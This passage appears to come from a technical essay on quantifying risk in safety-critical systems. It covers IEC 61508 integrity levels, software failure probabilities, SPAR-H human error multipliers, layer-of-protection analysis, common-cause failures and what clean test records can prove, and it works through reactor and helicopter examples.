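| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Suppose a chemical reactor would overheat dangerously once in ten years without protection, and its owners will tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The shutdown function has to make explosions 2,000 times rarer, so it may fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, which falls within SIL 3.

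Engineers can use measured failure rates to check whether the function's valves and sensors meet this target. For the software, the standard instead recommends development techniques, and the recommendations become stronger as the level rises. *What Is IEC 61508?*, a guide from the software tool vendor Perforce, gives two examples. Coding standards are recommended at SIL 1 and highly recommended from SIL 2 upwards. Forward traceability, linking each requirement to the later work that fulfils it, is recommended at SIL 1 and SIL 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

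In *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, a set of proposals for revising the standard, Ladkin (2010) argues that nobody has shown that software developed to the SIL 3 recommendations fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. A team that has followed the recommendations can easily come to believe that its software meets this target. The levels are defined by rates of dangerous failure, but Ladkin knows of no reliable figures that link those rates to the techniques alone, and testing can't practically confirm the targets. He calls it "disastrous" that the standard therefore sets a number for the software without requiring anyone to demonstrate that the software meets it.

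Ladkin describes companies that can connect their methods with results. He gives one to three errors per thousand lines as typical of safety-critical industrial code. Praxis, a British software firm that measured its own work over decades, demonstrated rates up to a hundred times lower. But such figures also reflect a company's culture and the continuity of its staff, which the standard does not require, so another company could adopt the same techniques and do much worse.

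An assessor can treat a team's measured error rate as evidence about its next program, even if that program has no history, provided that the people and methods stay much the same. The evidence is indirect because errors per thousand lines don't measure dangerous failures per demand. One error could make a program fail on every emergency shutdown, while fifty errors in a printing menu could endanger no one.

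In practice, assessors often check whether development work was done, which is easier than estimating how often the software will fail. In its checklist for software assessors, the 61508 Association (2023) asks for evidence, at every integrity level, that a software development plan exists.

### Giving the software no credit

If nobody can justify a probability for software failure, an assessor can assume that the software will fail and examine what would happen next. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, required manufacturers to assume a 100 per cent probability that software would fail to behave as specified when they classified it by the harm it could cause. Since a 2015 amendment, the classification has depended on the risk that remains after controls outside the software are considered. An explanatory annex still advises setting the probability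 of software failure to 1 because there is no agreed way to estimate it.

Suppose the software in a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein could command a fatal dose, and a separate mechanical limiter would fail to stop that dose one time in a thousand. If the software's failure probability is set to 1, the calculated probability of a fatal dose is one in a thousand. This is the chance of harm once the software has failed. It would be the chance of harm per treatment only if the software commanded a fatal dose in every treatment.

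Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, used a similar idea to produce a grade instead of a number. Assessors start every program at the highest of five likelihood levels (Peercy, 2013, *Risk-Informed Approach to Grading Software*). They lower the likelihood by one level for each major set of protections outside the software, such as hardware interlocks or independent reviews of its results. They then combine likelihood with consequence to decide how demanding the software practices should be.

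As an example, Peercy grades the risk of using MCNP5, a program that simulates radiation, to design a nuclear facility. A wrong result could lead to an unsafe design, which he places in the middle of five consequence levels. Design reviews, safety analyses that don't rely on the program, and independent tests of the facility could catch the mistake, so he lowers the likelihood by two levels, which makes the risk Moderate. Without that reduction, the risk would have been High and the laboratory would have had to apply stricter software practices. Peercy doesn't explain in his slides why he counts the three activities as two sets of protections. If each had counted separately, the likelihood would have dropped another level and the risk would have been Low.

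Under this approach, nobody gets credit for a claim about code that they can't support. It also directs attention to the limiter, the interlock or the independent test, which engineers can often examine more easily. But a carefully tested program gets the same starting grade as a hastily written one. An assessor who used only this method would have no reason to improve the software and couldn't say which of two programs needed work first. The method is also hard to apply when the outside protection contains software. A strict assessor would have to assume that this software fails too, which would leave a largely computerised system with almost no credited protection.

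### Inferring failures from the developers' work

Nuclear engineers have tried to estimate the missing probability of software failure with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked quantities where the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. Analysts enter what they know about how a team developed the software, and the network calculates the probability that it will fail.

Brookhaven National Laboratory built one such network with Korean researchers for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Experts rate the quality of the development and checking work in each phase of a project, and the network combines those ratings with the size of the software to estimate how many faults remain. It then converts that estimate into a probability of failure on demand.

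*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes BAHAMAS, a newer method that accounts for errors by the people who write the software. Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the US Department of Energy. Users choose a software failure and list the development tasks in each phase of the project. They then estimate the probability that a developer makes an error in each task and rate the quality of the reviews that should catch it. The method combines these inputs in a network to calculate the probability of the failure.

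A much simpler model with invented figures illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose a project has 20 tasks, developers make a dangerous error in 1 per cent of them, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those errors. Each task then has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaving a defect, and the software has about a 4 per cent chance of containing at least one. If a remaining defect causes a failure on one demand in 50, the overall probability of failure is about one in 1,300, which is within SIL 3. If the reviewers catch only half of the errors, the probability rises to about one in 500, which meets only SIL 2.

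Changing the reviewers' success rate moved the result by a whole integrity level, and a project would rarely have good data on that rate. The figure of one demand in 50 is even harder to justify, because it depends on a defect that nobody has found. Shorthill and colleagues caution that their analyses are demonstrations of the methods, based on limited design and testing information, and don't fully reflect any specific control system.

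These networks are still useful for comparing options. In the invented project, a manager can see that better reviews would more than halve the probability of failure, and that conclusion changes little if the figure of one demand in 50 is wrong. The absolute probability is less reliable because every uncertain input affects it.

### Requirements that rigour can't repair

Leveson blames almost all software-related accidents on flawed requirements, which careful development can't repair. In one of her Black Hawk scenarios, the flight control computers respond to a pilot's input differently from those in earlier aircraft, perhaps because nobody wrote a requirement to keep the familiar behaviour. Even if the programmers followed every recommended technique and the testers confirmed that the code met every requirement, the helicopter would still respond in a way the pilot didn't expect.

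Her objection also applies to the Bayesian networks. Analysts can estimate how often a programmer makes a mistake in a defined task, but the probability that a whole team has overlooked a dangerous situation is much harder to estimate, because the team doesn't know what is missing from its list.

Defenders of the standards can reply that the standards do cover requirements. The Department of Defense's standard requires an analysis of the software's requirements at index 1, 2 and 3, and its guidance describes both hazard analysis and rigorous development as essential. *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2014) explains that IEC 61508 derives the software's safety requirements from those of the whole system, which in turn depend on a hazard analysis that must come before software development. The paper defends this order, though it accepts that design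 and requirements usually influence each other in real projects.

This reply answers part of the objection. Leveson writes that rigour in software development has no effect on whether requirements are complete and accurate, because that is the job of system engineers. Her claim is too strong if the required tasks include a serious analysis of the requirements, which could reveal an omission. But the analysts can only compare the software's requirements with the hazards that somebody has identified. If the hazard analysis never considered a pilot who expects the controls to behave as they did in an older helicopter, analysts will probably not find the missing requirement at any level of rigour.

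The military guidance also lists under Low risk a requirement that would reduce safety if implemented as written, but that programmers have implemented safely. The aircraft may be safe for now, but only because the code differs from its specification. A programmer who later notices the mismatch might "correct" the code and make the aircraft unsafe.

Ladkin criticizes IEC 61508's software requirements but proposes to strengthen them. Developers would have to write precise requirements, check that they don't contradict one another, and check against a stated definition of completeness that they cover every scenario that could lead to a hazard. Operators would then have to deal with any hazard that the requirements had missed. He acknowledges that experts disagree about what completeness means. There is also reason to be cautious about any such reform. According to Osborne's (2024) doctoral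 thesis at the University of York, past attempts to improve software safety practice seem to have been largely ineffective, possibly because they didn't address the real obstacles.

Leveson would instead grade software by the controls on each scenario, as she does hardware and people. For the scenario in which the flight control computers command a change in the rotor for too long, she suggests two requirements besides comparing the position readings. The crew must see a caution if the computers lose contact with one of the rotor's actuators, and an alert if they stop receiving input from the pilot's control units for a set time. The risk is lower if the design includes these requirements.

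In this approach, rigour still counts as evidence that the code meets its requirements. A grade for a software control should therefore depend both on whether a requirement addresses the cause and on how well the team has shown that the code meets it.

### When a person is the control

Leveson points out that investigators often blame the crew after an accident, but risk assessments made beforehand often assume that the crew will recognise a problem and respond correctly. The official Black Hawk assessment rated a loss of external communication as relatively unlikely. It didn't include the conditions of an earlier accident, in 1994, when American F-15 fighters shot down two Black Hawks over Iraq. That accident involved lost communication between the helicopter crews, the fighter pilots and the controllers in a radar aircraft.

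Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a crew will make an error instead of assuming the crew is perfect. Many of its methods start with a nominal probability, the chance of error under ordinary conditions, and multiply it by values for performance shaping factors. These factors are features of the person, the task or the surroundings that make errors more or less likely.

SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and published in 2005, is one of the simpler methods. It uses a nominal error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is wrong and what to do) and 0.001 for action (carrying out the response). It adjusts these probabilities for eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and how the organisation runs its work.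 The table shows some of the multipliers for a nuclear plant producing power. An ordinary condition has a multiplier of 1.

| Factor | Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Not enough | Failure certain | Failure certain |
| Available time | Barely enough | 10 | 10 |
| Stress | High | 2 | 2 |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 | 5 |
| Experience and training | Low | 10 | 3 |
| Experience and training | High | 0.5 | 0.5 |
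| Procedures | Available but poor | 5 | 5 |
| Displays and controls | Missing or misleading | 50 | 50 |
| Displays and controls | Poor | 10 | 10 |
| Displays and controls | Good | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a cooling pump stops and an operator has to recognise the problem and start a spare. The operator is under high stress and the display is poor, but everything else is ordinary. The probability of a wrong diagnosis is 0.01 × 2 × 10, or 0.2. The switch for the spare pump is easy to find and use, so only stress affects the action, and its error probability is 0.001 × 2, or 0.002. Adding the two gives a failure probability of about 0.2, or one in five.

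The calculation also shows that replacing the poor display would help much more than further training. Raising the operator's training from ordinary to high would halve the probability of failure, to about one in ten. Replacing the display with a good one would reduce it to 0.012, or about one in 80.

If the operator is also new to the job, low training multiplies the probability of a diagnosis error by another 10, which gives 0.01 × 200, or 2. A probability can't be greater than 1, so SPAR-H uses a correction when three or more factors are worse than ordinary. If *n* is the nominal probability and *m* is the product of the multipliers, the adjusted probability is *nm* / (*n*(*m* − 1) + 1). Here that is 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67, for an inexperienced operator with a poor display under high stress.

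The accuracy of these results depends on the multipliers and the assessor's choices. SPAR-H's multipliers draw heavily on earlier methods and on judgement, and only comparison with observed errors can show whether they are about right. The factors overlap, since an operator who is short of time is usually also under stress, so an assessor who applies both multipliers may count the same difficulty twice. Rating a display "misleading" instead of "poor" multiplies the estimated error probability by five before any correction. Using the multipliers in a cockpit or a hospital adds uncertainty, because they were designed for nuclear plants.

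Even so, SPAR-H has an advantage over scales that grade a control by its type. Those scales rank an alert above training, but an alert that needs a human response prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. If the pump alarm sounds 999 times in 1,000 and the operator fails one time in five, the alarm and operator together still fail about one time in five. A more reliable alarm would hardly change that, so an assessor should grade the alarm and the response as one control.

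A human operator sometimes deserves no credit as a control. If an explosion follows the alarm within ten seconds and the operator needs a minute to respond, SPAR-H sets the probability of failure to 1, however good the training. It does the same if the operator is unfit to do the task. Assessors should be careful with the Department of Defense's definition of a semi-autonomous display because, read literally, it covers cases in which the crew has no more time than it needs to respond. They should measure the response time, preferably with ordinary crews in a simulator, before counting the crew as a safeguard.

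A check should also get no credit if the person has no way of discovering the problem. In SPAR-H, missing or misleading information multiplies the probability of a diagnosis error by 50, which still leaves the operator an even chance of a correct diagnosis when all other conditions are ordinary. That is too generous if no instrument, sound or movement reveals that anything is wrong.

Finally, the check must be able to catch an error that the first person missed. After a first error, SPAR-H raises the probability of a second when the same crew performs both tasks close together in time and place, and in the extreme case treats the second as certain. A second pilot who reads the same false altitude from the same instrument adds no protection against it. Likewise, if a defect suppresses the de-icing caution, an assessor can't count the crew as a remaining safeguard just because they were trained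 to respond to it. The crew would need another sign that the generator has failed, and enough time to act on it.

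## Combining several controls into one grade

Most causes have more than one control. A helicopter might have a warning for the loss of a generator, and its operators might also train the crew to respond. An assessor who has graded each control still needs a single grade for the cause, because each cause gets only one row of the risk matrix.

Assessors can add the controls' scores, multiply their chances of failure, or base the grade on the weakest control alone. The same controls can be graded several rows higher or lower on the matrix depending on which rule is used.

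### Adding the scores

Gregorian and Yoo give a design change a score of 3, detection with a response 2, and training or procedures 1. Analysts add the highest score of each type to get the combined mitigation effectiveness score. They use this total, which can't exceed 6, to place the cause in a band that replaces one of the likelihood rows.

| Combined score | Band | Row it replaces | Controls that produce it |
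|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Least effective | Frequent | None |
| 1 | Somewhat effective | Probable | Training only |
| 2–3 | Moderately effective | Occasional | Detection, with or without training, or a design change alone |
| 4–5 | Very effective | Remote | A design change plus either training or detection |
| 6 | Most effective | Improbable | All three types |
| No number | Eliminated | Eliminated | Any that the analysts judge to remove the cause |

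In the scenario where the operator misunderstands the flight controls, two alerting systems score 2 each and training scores 1. Only one of the alerting systems counts, so the total is 3. In the scenario where faulty wiring blocks a command, the total is also 3, all from redundant wiring. Both scenarios are in the Occasional row.

Gregorian and Yoo count each type of control once because they think any figure for the benefit of a second control of the same type would be a guess. Three training measures together therefore still score 1, whereas simple addition would make them equal to one design change. This is sensible if the same crew takes all three courses, since panic or tiredness could make all three fail at once.

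The rule is less convincing for design changes. A fuel tank that withstands gunfire and a reserve tank outside the aircraft together score 3, the same as either alone, although the reserve tank also helps if the main system fails for a reason other than gunfire.

The rule treats controls of different types as if they were independent, but they often aren't. An alert and the training to respond to it can add up to 3, but both fail if the pilot is too busy to react. An assessor should grade them as one control, as with the pump alarm and its operator.

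The bands also make a control's value depend on the other controls present. Training moves a cause with no other controls from Frequent to Probable. It doesn't change the level of a cause that already has an alert, because scores of 2 and 3 are in the same band. If the cause already has both an alert and a design change, training moves it from Remote to Improbable. For a Catastrophic hazard, that last change lowers the risk from Serious to Medium, so a single training course could let the program manager accept a risk that would otherwise go to a more senior official. Gregorian and Yoo offer no evidence that the effect of training varies in this way.

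### The incapacitated pilot

The hardest grade to explain is the thesis's "Eliminated" for the scenario in which enemy fire or illness incapacitates the pilot. Of the three measures, the pilot-monitoring system scores 2, and the autonomous mode and the remote control score 3 each. The rule gives a total of 3 + 2 = 5, which is in the Remote row.

In their slides, Yoo and Gregorian add a fourth measure, simulator training, which scores 1. This would bring the total to 6, or Improbable, but the slides also show the scenario as eliminated.

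No arithmetic produces this result. According to the fourth chapter of the thesis, "a specific combination" of controls can eliminate a cause that none of them could eliminate alone. In its example, the pilot is incapacitated, the monitor detects the problem, and the autonomous mode flies the aircraft. In the fifth chapter, Gregorian and Yoo calculate the score of 5, then state that they "assess" the scenario as eliminated when all three measures are in place. They give no test for which combinations qualify. The slides define elimination more narrowly, as something achieved through design, but keep the grade for this scenario.

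Another pair of grades shows how much this leaves to judgement. In one scenario, the operator dismisses an alert, forgets that the aircraft is still partly autonomous, and makes a control input that conflicts with the automation. The thesis records this scenario as eliminated by better alerts and a system that monitors the aircraft's condition. Yet it gives the same two measures a combined score of only 5 against inadequate feedback to the operator, a broader hazard that includes this scenario. Gregorian and Yoo don't argue that a broad hazard is harder to eliminate than one scenario within it, though it may well be, and their slides lower the scenario's grade from eliminated to 6.

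The grade of Eliminated for pilot incapacitation isn't justified, because a likelihood grade has to allow for the times when controls don't work. An incapacitated pilot would no longer cause a crash if all the measures worked, but the same is true of any adequate control. The monitor could miss a pilot who is sitting upright but confused, and the enemy fire that injures the pilot could also damage the monitor. The thesis treats jamming of the remote link as a separate scenario and scores it 5, so jamming isn't eliminated. The simulator training might help a second pilot or one who is only partly incapacitated, but not an unconscious pilot flying alone.

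Gregorian and Yoo also combine the effects on severity, by averaging the severity expected with each control and rounding towards the worse category. In the slides, the first three measures each reduce the severity to Negligible (category 4), but training reduces it only to Critical (category 2). The average is 3.5, which rounds to 3, or Marginal. Adding training would therefore make the expected harm look worse. The slides instead show Negligible, which matches a rule in the thesis that assigns that category to every eliminated scenario. Neither grade reflects the most important outcome, which is that the crash is as deadly as before if the measures fail.

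### Multiplying the chances of failure

Chemical engineers usually combine controls by multiplication, using a method called layer of protection analysis. The analyst estimates the frequency of an initiating event, such as a loss of cooling, and multiplies it by each protection layer's probability of failure on demand. The standard text is *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety.

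Suppose a reactor loses its cooling once a year. The plant's ordinary control system should then cut off the feed, but fails one time in ten. An operator who hears a separate alarm should shut the reactor down, but also fails one time in ten. A relief valve should release the pressure, but fails one time in a hundred. The reactor will burst 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

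This approach suits an event with no incident history because there may still be records of the individual failures that would lead to it. For example, a type of reactor may never have burst, but plants lose cooling and test relief valves often enough to count failures of both.

AIChE publishes typical credits in a corrected table for the book, alongside the much wider ranges found in the literature and in industry.

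| Layer | Failure probability used in the book | Range elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Rupture disc, which bursts to release pressure | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Ordinary process control system | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |

The book's figures are for screening, and they assume adequate design, inspection and maintenance. The reactor in the example would burst once in 1,000 years if its relief valve were at the bad end of its range, and once in 10 million years if the valve were at the good end. An analyst who uses the standard credit without examining the valve gets a typical result, which may be far from the right one for that plant.

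According to Primatech, a process safety consultancy, a safeguard must at least be effective, independent and auditable to receive credit, and analysts often make mistakes in judging this. Effectiveness depends on the scenario. The relief devices at Moerdijk worked as designed but couldn't release the gas fast enough, so a credit of 1 in 100 would have been wrong for that reaction even if the valves had opened every time.

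GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a software manual, applies similar tests to a vessel that separates liquid from high-pressure gas. If the liquid falls too low, gas can escape downstream and rupture other equipment, so a controller closes a valve when the level drops. The manual counts a low-level alarm as a further layer of protection in case the controller fails. The alarm has its own connections to the vessel and its own control hardware, staff can inspect it routinely, it is available at least 90 per cent of the time, and it measures the liquid level directly.

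However, the 90 per cent should cover the operator's response and the valve as well as the alarm. If the original valve has stuck open, the operator needs a different one. Primatech says more generally that a safeguard may count as an independent layer in one scenario but not in another.

The estimate can change a great deal if the controls are not independent. If the alarm in the reactor example came from the same control system that cuts off the feed, the analyst could credit only one of the two, and the estimate would rise to once in 1,000 years. If the cooling was lost because that control system had failed, neither would count, leaving only the relief valve, and the reactor would burst once in 100 years. Under AIChE's table, the control system counts only if it had no part in the initiating event.

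Adding points gives the same answer as multiplying probabilities if an assessor gives each layer one point for every factor of ten by which it reduces accidents. The alarm then gets 1 and the relief valve gets 2. On this scale, the thesis's 3 for a design change would mean that the change fails once in 1,000 demands, and its 2 for detection would mean that detection fails once in 100. Gregorian and Yoo don't claim this, and the 2 for detection would often be too high, since an operator who fails one time in five would get less than one point. Three training measures could match one design change on this scale, but only if each stopped nine out of ten of the accidents that got past the other two.

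### When the weakest part decides

Multiplication assumes that each layer could stop the accident by itself. But many controls form a chain in which every part has to work. For example, if a pilot is incapacitated, the monitor must detect it before the autonomous mode or the remote operator can take over, unless the remote operator notices some other way.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the monitor misses one incapacitated pilot in 100, the autonomous mode fails one time in 100, and the remote operator fails one time in 10. Multiplying all three gives one crash in 100,000 cases. But the other two controls start only if the monitor detects the problem, so the helicopter will crash in at least one case in 100. Adding the cases where the monitor works but both of the others fail raises this to about one in 90. Multiplication made the protection look more than 1,000 times better than it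 was.

Taking the weakest link is the safer rule for a chain like this. It also shows where to spend money, which here is on the monitor, because a better autopilot would hardly change the result. The rule can still be slightly optimistic because every extra part adds its own chance of failure. For example, a chain of ten parts that each fail one time in 100 fails about one time in ten.

Under this method, the pilot's three measures count as a single control that detects a problem and responds to it. That control scores 2, which puts it in the Occasional row. If the severity stays Catastrophic, as it should when the measures can fail, the risk is High and only the acquisition executive can accept it. The thesis gives the same three measures a grade at which nobody has to accept the risk.

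The weakest-link rule is too harsh for true backups, where any one control is enough. If a relief valve fails one time in 100 and an operator fails one time in ten, both will fail together at most one time in 100, even if their failures are completely linked. An assessor who doesn't know whether two backups are independent should therefore use the grade of the stronger one. It makes sense to use the weaker one's grade only when there is doubt about the stronger one, for example because nobody has inspected the valve for years.

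### Controls that fail together

When controls are neither fully independent nor completely linked, engineers need to estimate how often one cause defeats several of them. They call such an event a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading this work and trace the first guideline to a 1975 reactor safety study.

The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It divides a control's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect every control in the group. The letter β stands for the shared fraction. If each of two controls fails with probability *q*, the chance that both fail is approximately:

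β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

The chance that both controls fail is the chance of a shared failure plus the chance that they fail separately. If each control fails one time in 100 and 10 per cent of those failures have a shared cause, the chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The chance that both fail separately is (0.9 × 0.01)², or 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about 1 in 930. If the controls were independent, it would be 1 in 10,000.

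The shared failures account for more than nine-tenths of the total, and some versions of the model count only those. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a reliability software manual, leaves out multiple independent failures, so its estimate here would be 1 in 1,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two controls both fail | Three controls all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
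| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | About 1 in 930 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 20% | About 1 in 480 | About 1 in 500 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

When the shared fraction is 10 per cent, adding a third control of the same kind barely improves the result. The designers would do better to keep two controls and halve that fraction to 5 per cent, which would improve it to about 1 in 1,700.

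The model is crude because it assumes a shared cause always disables the whole group. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts, also covers more detailed methods, including the alpha-factor model, which allows for causes that disable only some of the controls. These methods need more data. The nuclear industry has a database of common-cause failures, which Idaho National Laboratory has sorted by what went wrong and by what linked the failed components.

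A new kind of system has no such database, so the assessor has to judge the shared fraction. IEC 61508 includes a procedure for estimating it. The table shows how much the combined figure depends on this fraction, and the assessor should be suspicious of any very low combined figure that assumes no shared causes. For two copies of one program, as on Ariane 5, the shared fraction of software failures is close to 100 per cent.

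Using different equipment gives limited protection against controls failing together. Nuclear plants have emergency diesel generators for when the outside power supply fails, and NRC analysts pool failure data on generators from several makers. They accept that very different designs may be less likely to fail together, but in most cases they consider pooling justified because the generators in one plant will probably still share surroundings and maintenance practices.

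For digital equipment, Shorthill and colleagues group components by shared inputs, functional requirements and designs. Two programs written by different engineers in different languages can still fail together if both read the same false temperature or both correctly follow the same mistaken requirement.

### Checking for shared causes

Before multiplying, or adding scores as if the controls were independent, an assessor should look for anything that could defeat more than one of them. The table lists common causes of such shared failures and a practical check for each.

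| What the controls share | How one cause could defeat them | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One team | The designers made the same wrong assumption about both | Ask people who worked on neither control to write down what each one assumes, then compare the lists |
| One configuration | A wrong setting or a single bypass switch disables both | Change each shared setting on a test system and see which controls stop working |
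| One supplier | The same defective part or piece of code is in both | Trace parts and software to their original makers and versions |
| One input | A false reading misleads both | Feed in a false value and see whether both accept it |
| One power supply or location | A power cut, fire or flood stops both | Cut the supply in a test, and follow the cables and pipes on site |
| One maintenance crew | A technician repeats the same mistake on both | Check the work records, and have different people service the controls on different days |
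| One operator | The person is busy, absent or mistaken | Run a drill in which the operator does nothing and see which controls still act |
| The initiating event | The event that starts the accident also damages the control | For each initiating event, list the controls it could disable |
| One budget | Managers cut spending on several protections at once | Count how many protections were out of service on the same day in the past year |

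A shared budget is easy to overlook because engineering drawings don't show it as a link between controls. At Bhopal, economic pressure helped weaken several protections that would have looked separate on paper. Shared suppliers can be just as hard to trace, since two competing products may contain the same software library and two AI safeguards may run on the same model.

A control that fails a check can still be useful. If both controls read the same sensor, the designers can add a second sensor of a different kind, or the assessor can count the two controls as one. Passing a check rules out only the shared cause that somebody thought to look for, which is a reason to keep some allowance for shared failures even when the controls pass every check.

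The incapacitated pilot's helicopter would fail at least one of these checks. In the thesis's design, the remote operator sends commands to the same onboard software that flies the aircraft in autonomous mode. A fault in that software could disable both autonomous mode and remote control when the pilot collapses, however well the monitor works. Until someone shows that the operator can fly the helicopter without that software, an assessor should count them as one control.

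## Turning a grade into a probability and revising it

The words on the likelihood scale, such as "Remote", only put events in order, and Leveson points out that nobody can do sophisticated calculations with an ordered scale. A fleet manager can't work out how many aircraft to expect to lose to a cause graded "Remote" until somebody attaches a number to the word and states what the number counts.

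### The numbers behind the words

The Department of Defense's standard suggests numbers in an appendix that programs don't have to follow. The US Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017), a bulletin on deciding whether aircraft are safe to fly, uses the same words with different numbers.

| Likelihood level | Standard's appendix | Air Force bulletin, per flight hour or sortie |
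|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 or more |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Less than 1 in a million |

(The appendix figures come from the 2012 text. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists a version amended in September 2023 as the current one, so a program should take its bounds from there.)

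In the appendix, Remote covers a thousandfold range, while Probable and Occasional each cover a tenfold one. McAllister and Turner explain in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* that the committee choosing the numbers had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time, so it skipped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work and appealed because it seemed unapproachable.

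None of this relates to how well particular controls work. Gregorian and Yoo's scoring puts a cause with a design change and some training in the Remote row. An assessor who then uses that row's probability of "less than 1 in 1,000" has no evidence that such a pair of controls achieves that rate. The standard does at least require programs to document any numerical definitions they use, so a reader can see which numbers the assessor meant.

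The assessor also has to choose a unit. The appendix allows the life of one item, a missile firing, a flight hour, a mile or a year of service, and a poor choice makes the words contradict the numbers. The verbal definition of a Probable event says it will happen several times in an item's life, but if the unit is one item's life, the appendix gives it a chance of no more than 1 in 10. The words and numbers fit much better if the unit is a single use and each item has about a thousand uses, because a Probable event would then happen 10 to 100 times in an item's life and an Occasional one 1 to 10 times.

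The choice of unit can even change who accepts the risk. Suppose a fatal hazard has a chance of 5 in a million per flight hour, on an aircraft whose sorties average four hours. Under the Air Force's bounds, that hourly rate makes the hazard Remote and the risk Serious. The chance per sortie is about 20 in a million, which makes the hazard Occasional and the risk High. Program offices may use either unit, but the Air Force encourages those with crewed aircraft to count by sortie because that is more cautious.

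### From one task to many

A probability per task also says little until somebody multiplies it up to the number of tasks. If the chance of an accident on one task is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* tasks without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one accident is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table shows the result for a chance of 1 in 100,000 per task.

| Number of tasks | Chance of at least one accident |
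|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% |

In 100,000 tasks, the average number of accidents is one. There is a 37 per cent chance of none and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. The formula assumes that *p* stays the same and that one task's outcome doesn't affect another's. If accidents cluster because many tasks share a cause, the average is unchanged, but there will be longer periods without accidents and more accidents on the days when they happen.

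The Air Force's bulletin makes the same point with a hazard that destroys an aircraft once in 100,000 flight hours. A 100-hour test program has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing an aircraft to it, while a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year will lose one a year on average. The hazard has the same likelihood level in both cases, so the Air Force has assessors report both the grade and the losses they expect over a stated period.

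Software can have many chances to fail in a short time. A digital flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so if it failed on 1 input in 100,000, it would probably fail within its first three hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that to have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, such a system could fail on no more than about 3 inputs in a million billion.

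That target is so strict because a large fleet flies for a great many hours. The usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that this would still leave about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, and each one adds its own chance of such a failure.

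### What a clean record proves

Engineers often have no accidents to count but do have a run of tests or operations in which nothing went wrong. Such a run sets an upper limit on the failure probability. To find it, the assessor looks for the failure probability at which a clean run of *n* demands would happen only 5 per cent of the time, by solving:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a control has worked every time in a long run of *n* trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A control that failed more often than this would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean record. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 arises because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

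To support a claim of no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands, a control therefore needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. A claim of 1 in a million, the boundary of Improbable, needs 3 million. If one failure occurs along the way, the 1 in 10,000 claim needs about 47,000 demands instead. Ten clean launches, as in the earlier rocket example, are compatible at the same level of confidence with a rocket that fails about one time in four. (For so short a run, the exact equation gives 26 per cent and the shortcut gives 30.)

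Real use will never provide enough demands to test a control that is rarely needed. The shutdown function in the earlier reactor example was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 2,000, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 6,000 demands without a failure. The reactor would overheat only once in ten years, so one plant would need 60,000 years to produce that many demands, and testers have to simulate them instead.

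Simulated demands count as evidence only if they resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the software will receive in use, and that nobody knows how to convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability in another. Thirty thousand tests in which a reactor overheats slowly provide almost no evidence about what happens when it overheats fast. Tests that are nearly identical also provide less evidence than the same number of distinct tests.

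A person or program also has to detect each failure. If the checker misses half of them, a clean record of *n* demands supports a bound of only 6/*n*. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a later review of their own argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests practical, and that the remaining doubt is increasingly about whether the test equipment and the checker can be trusted.

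### Where testing runs out

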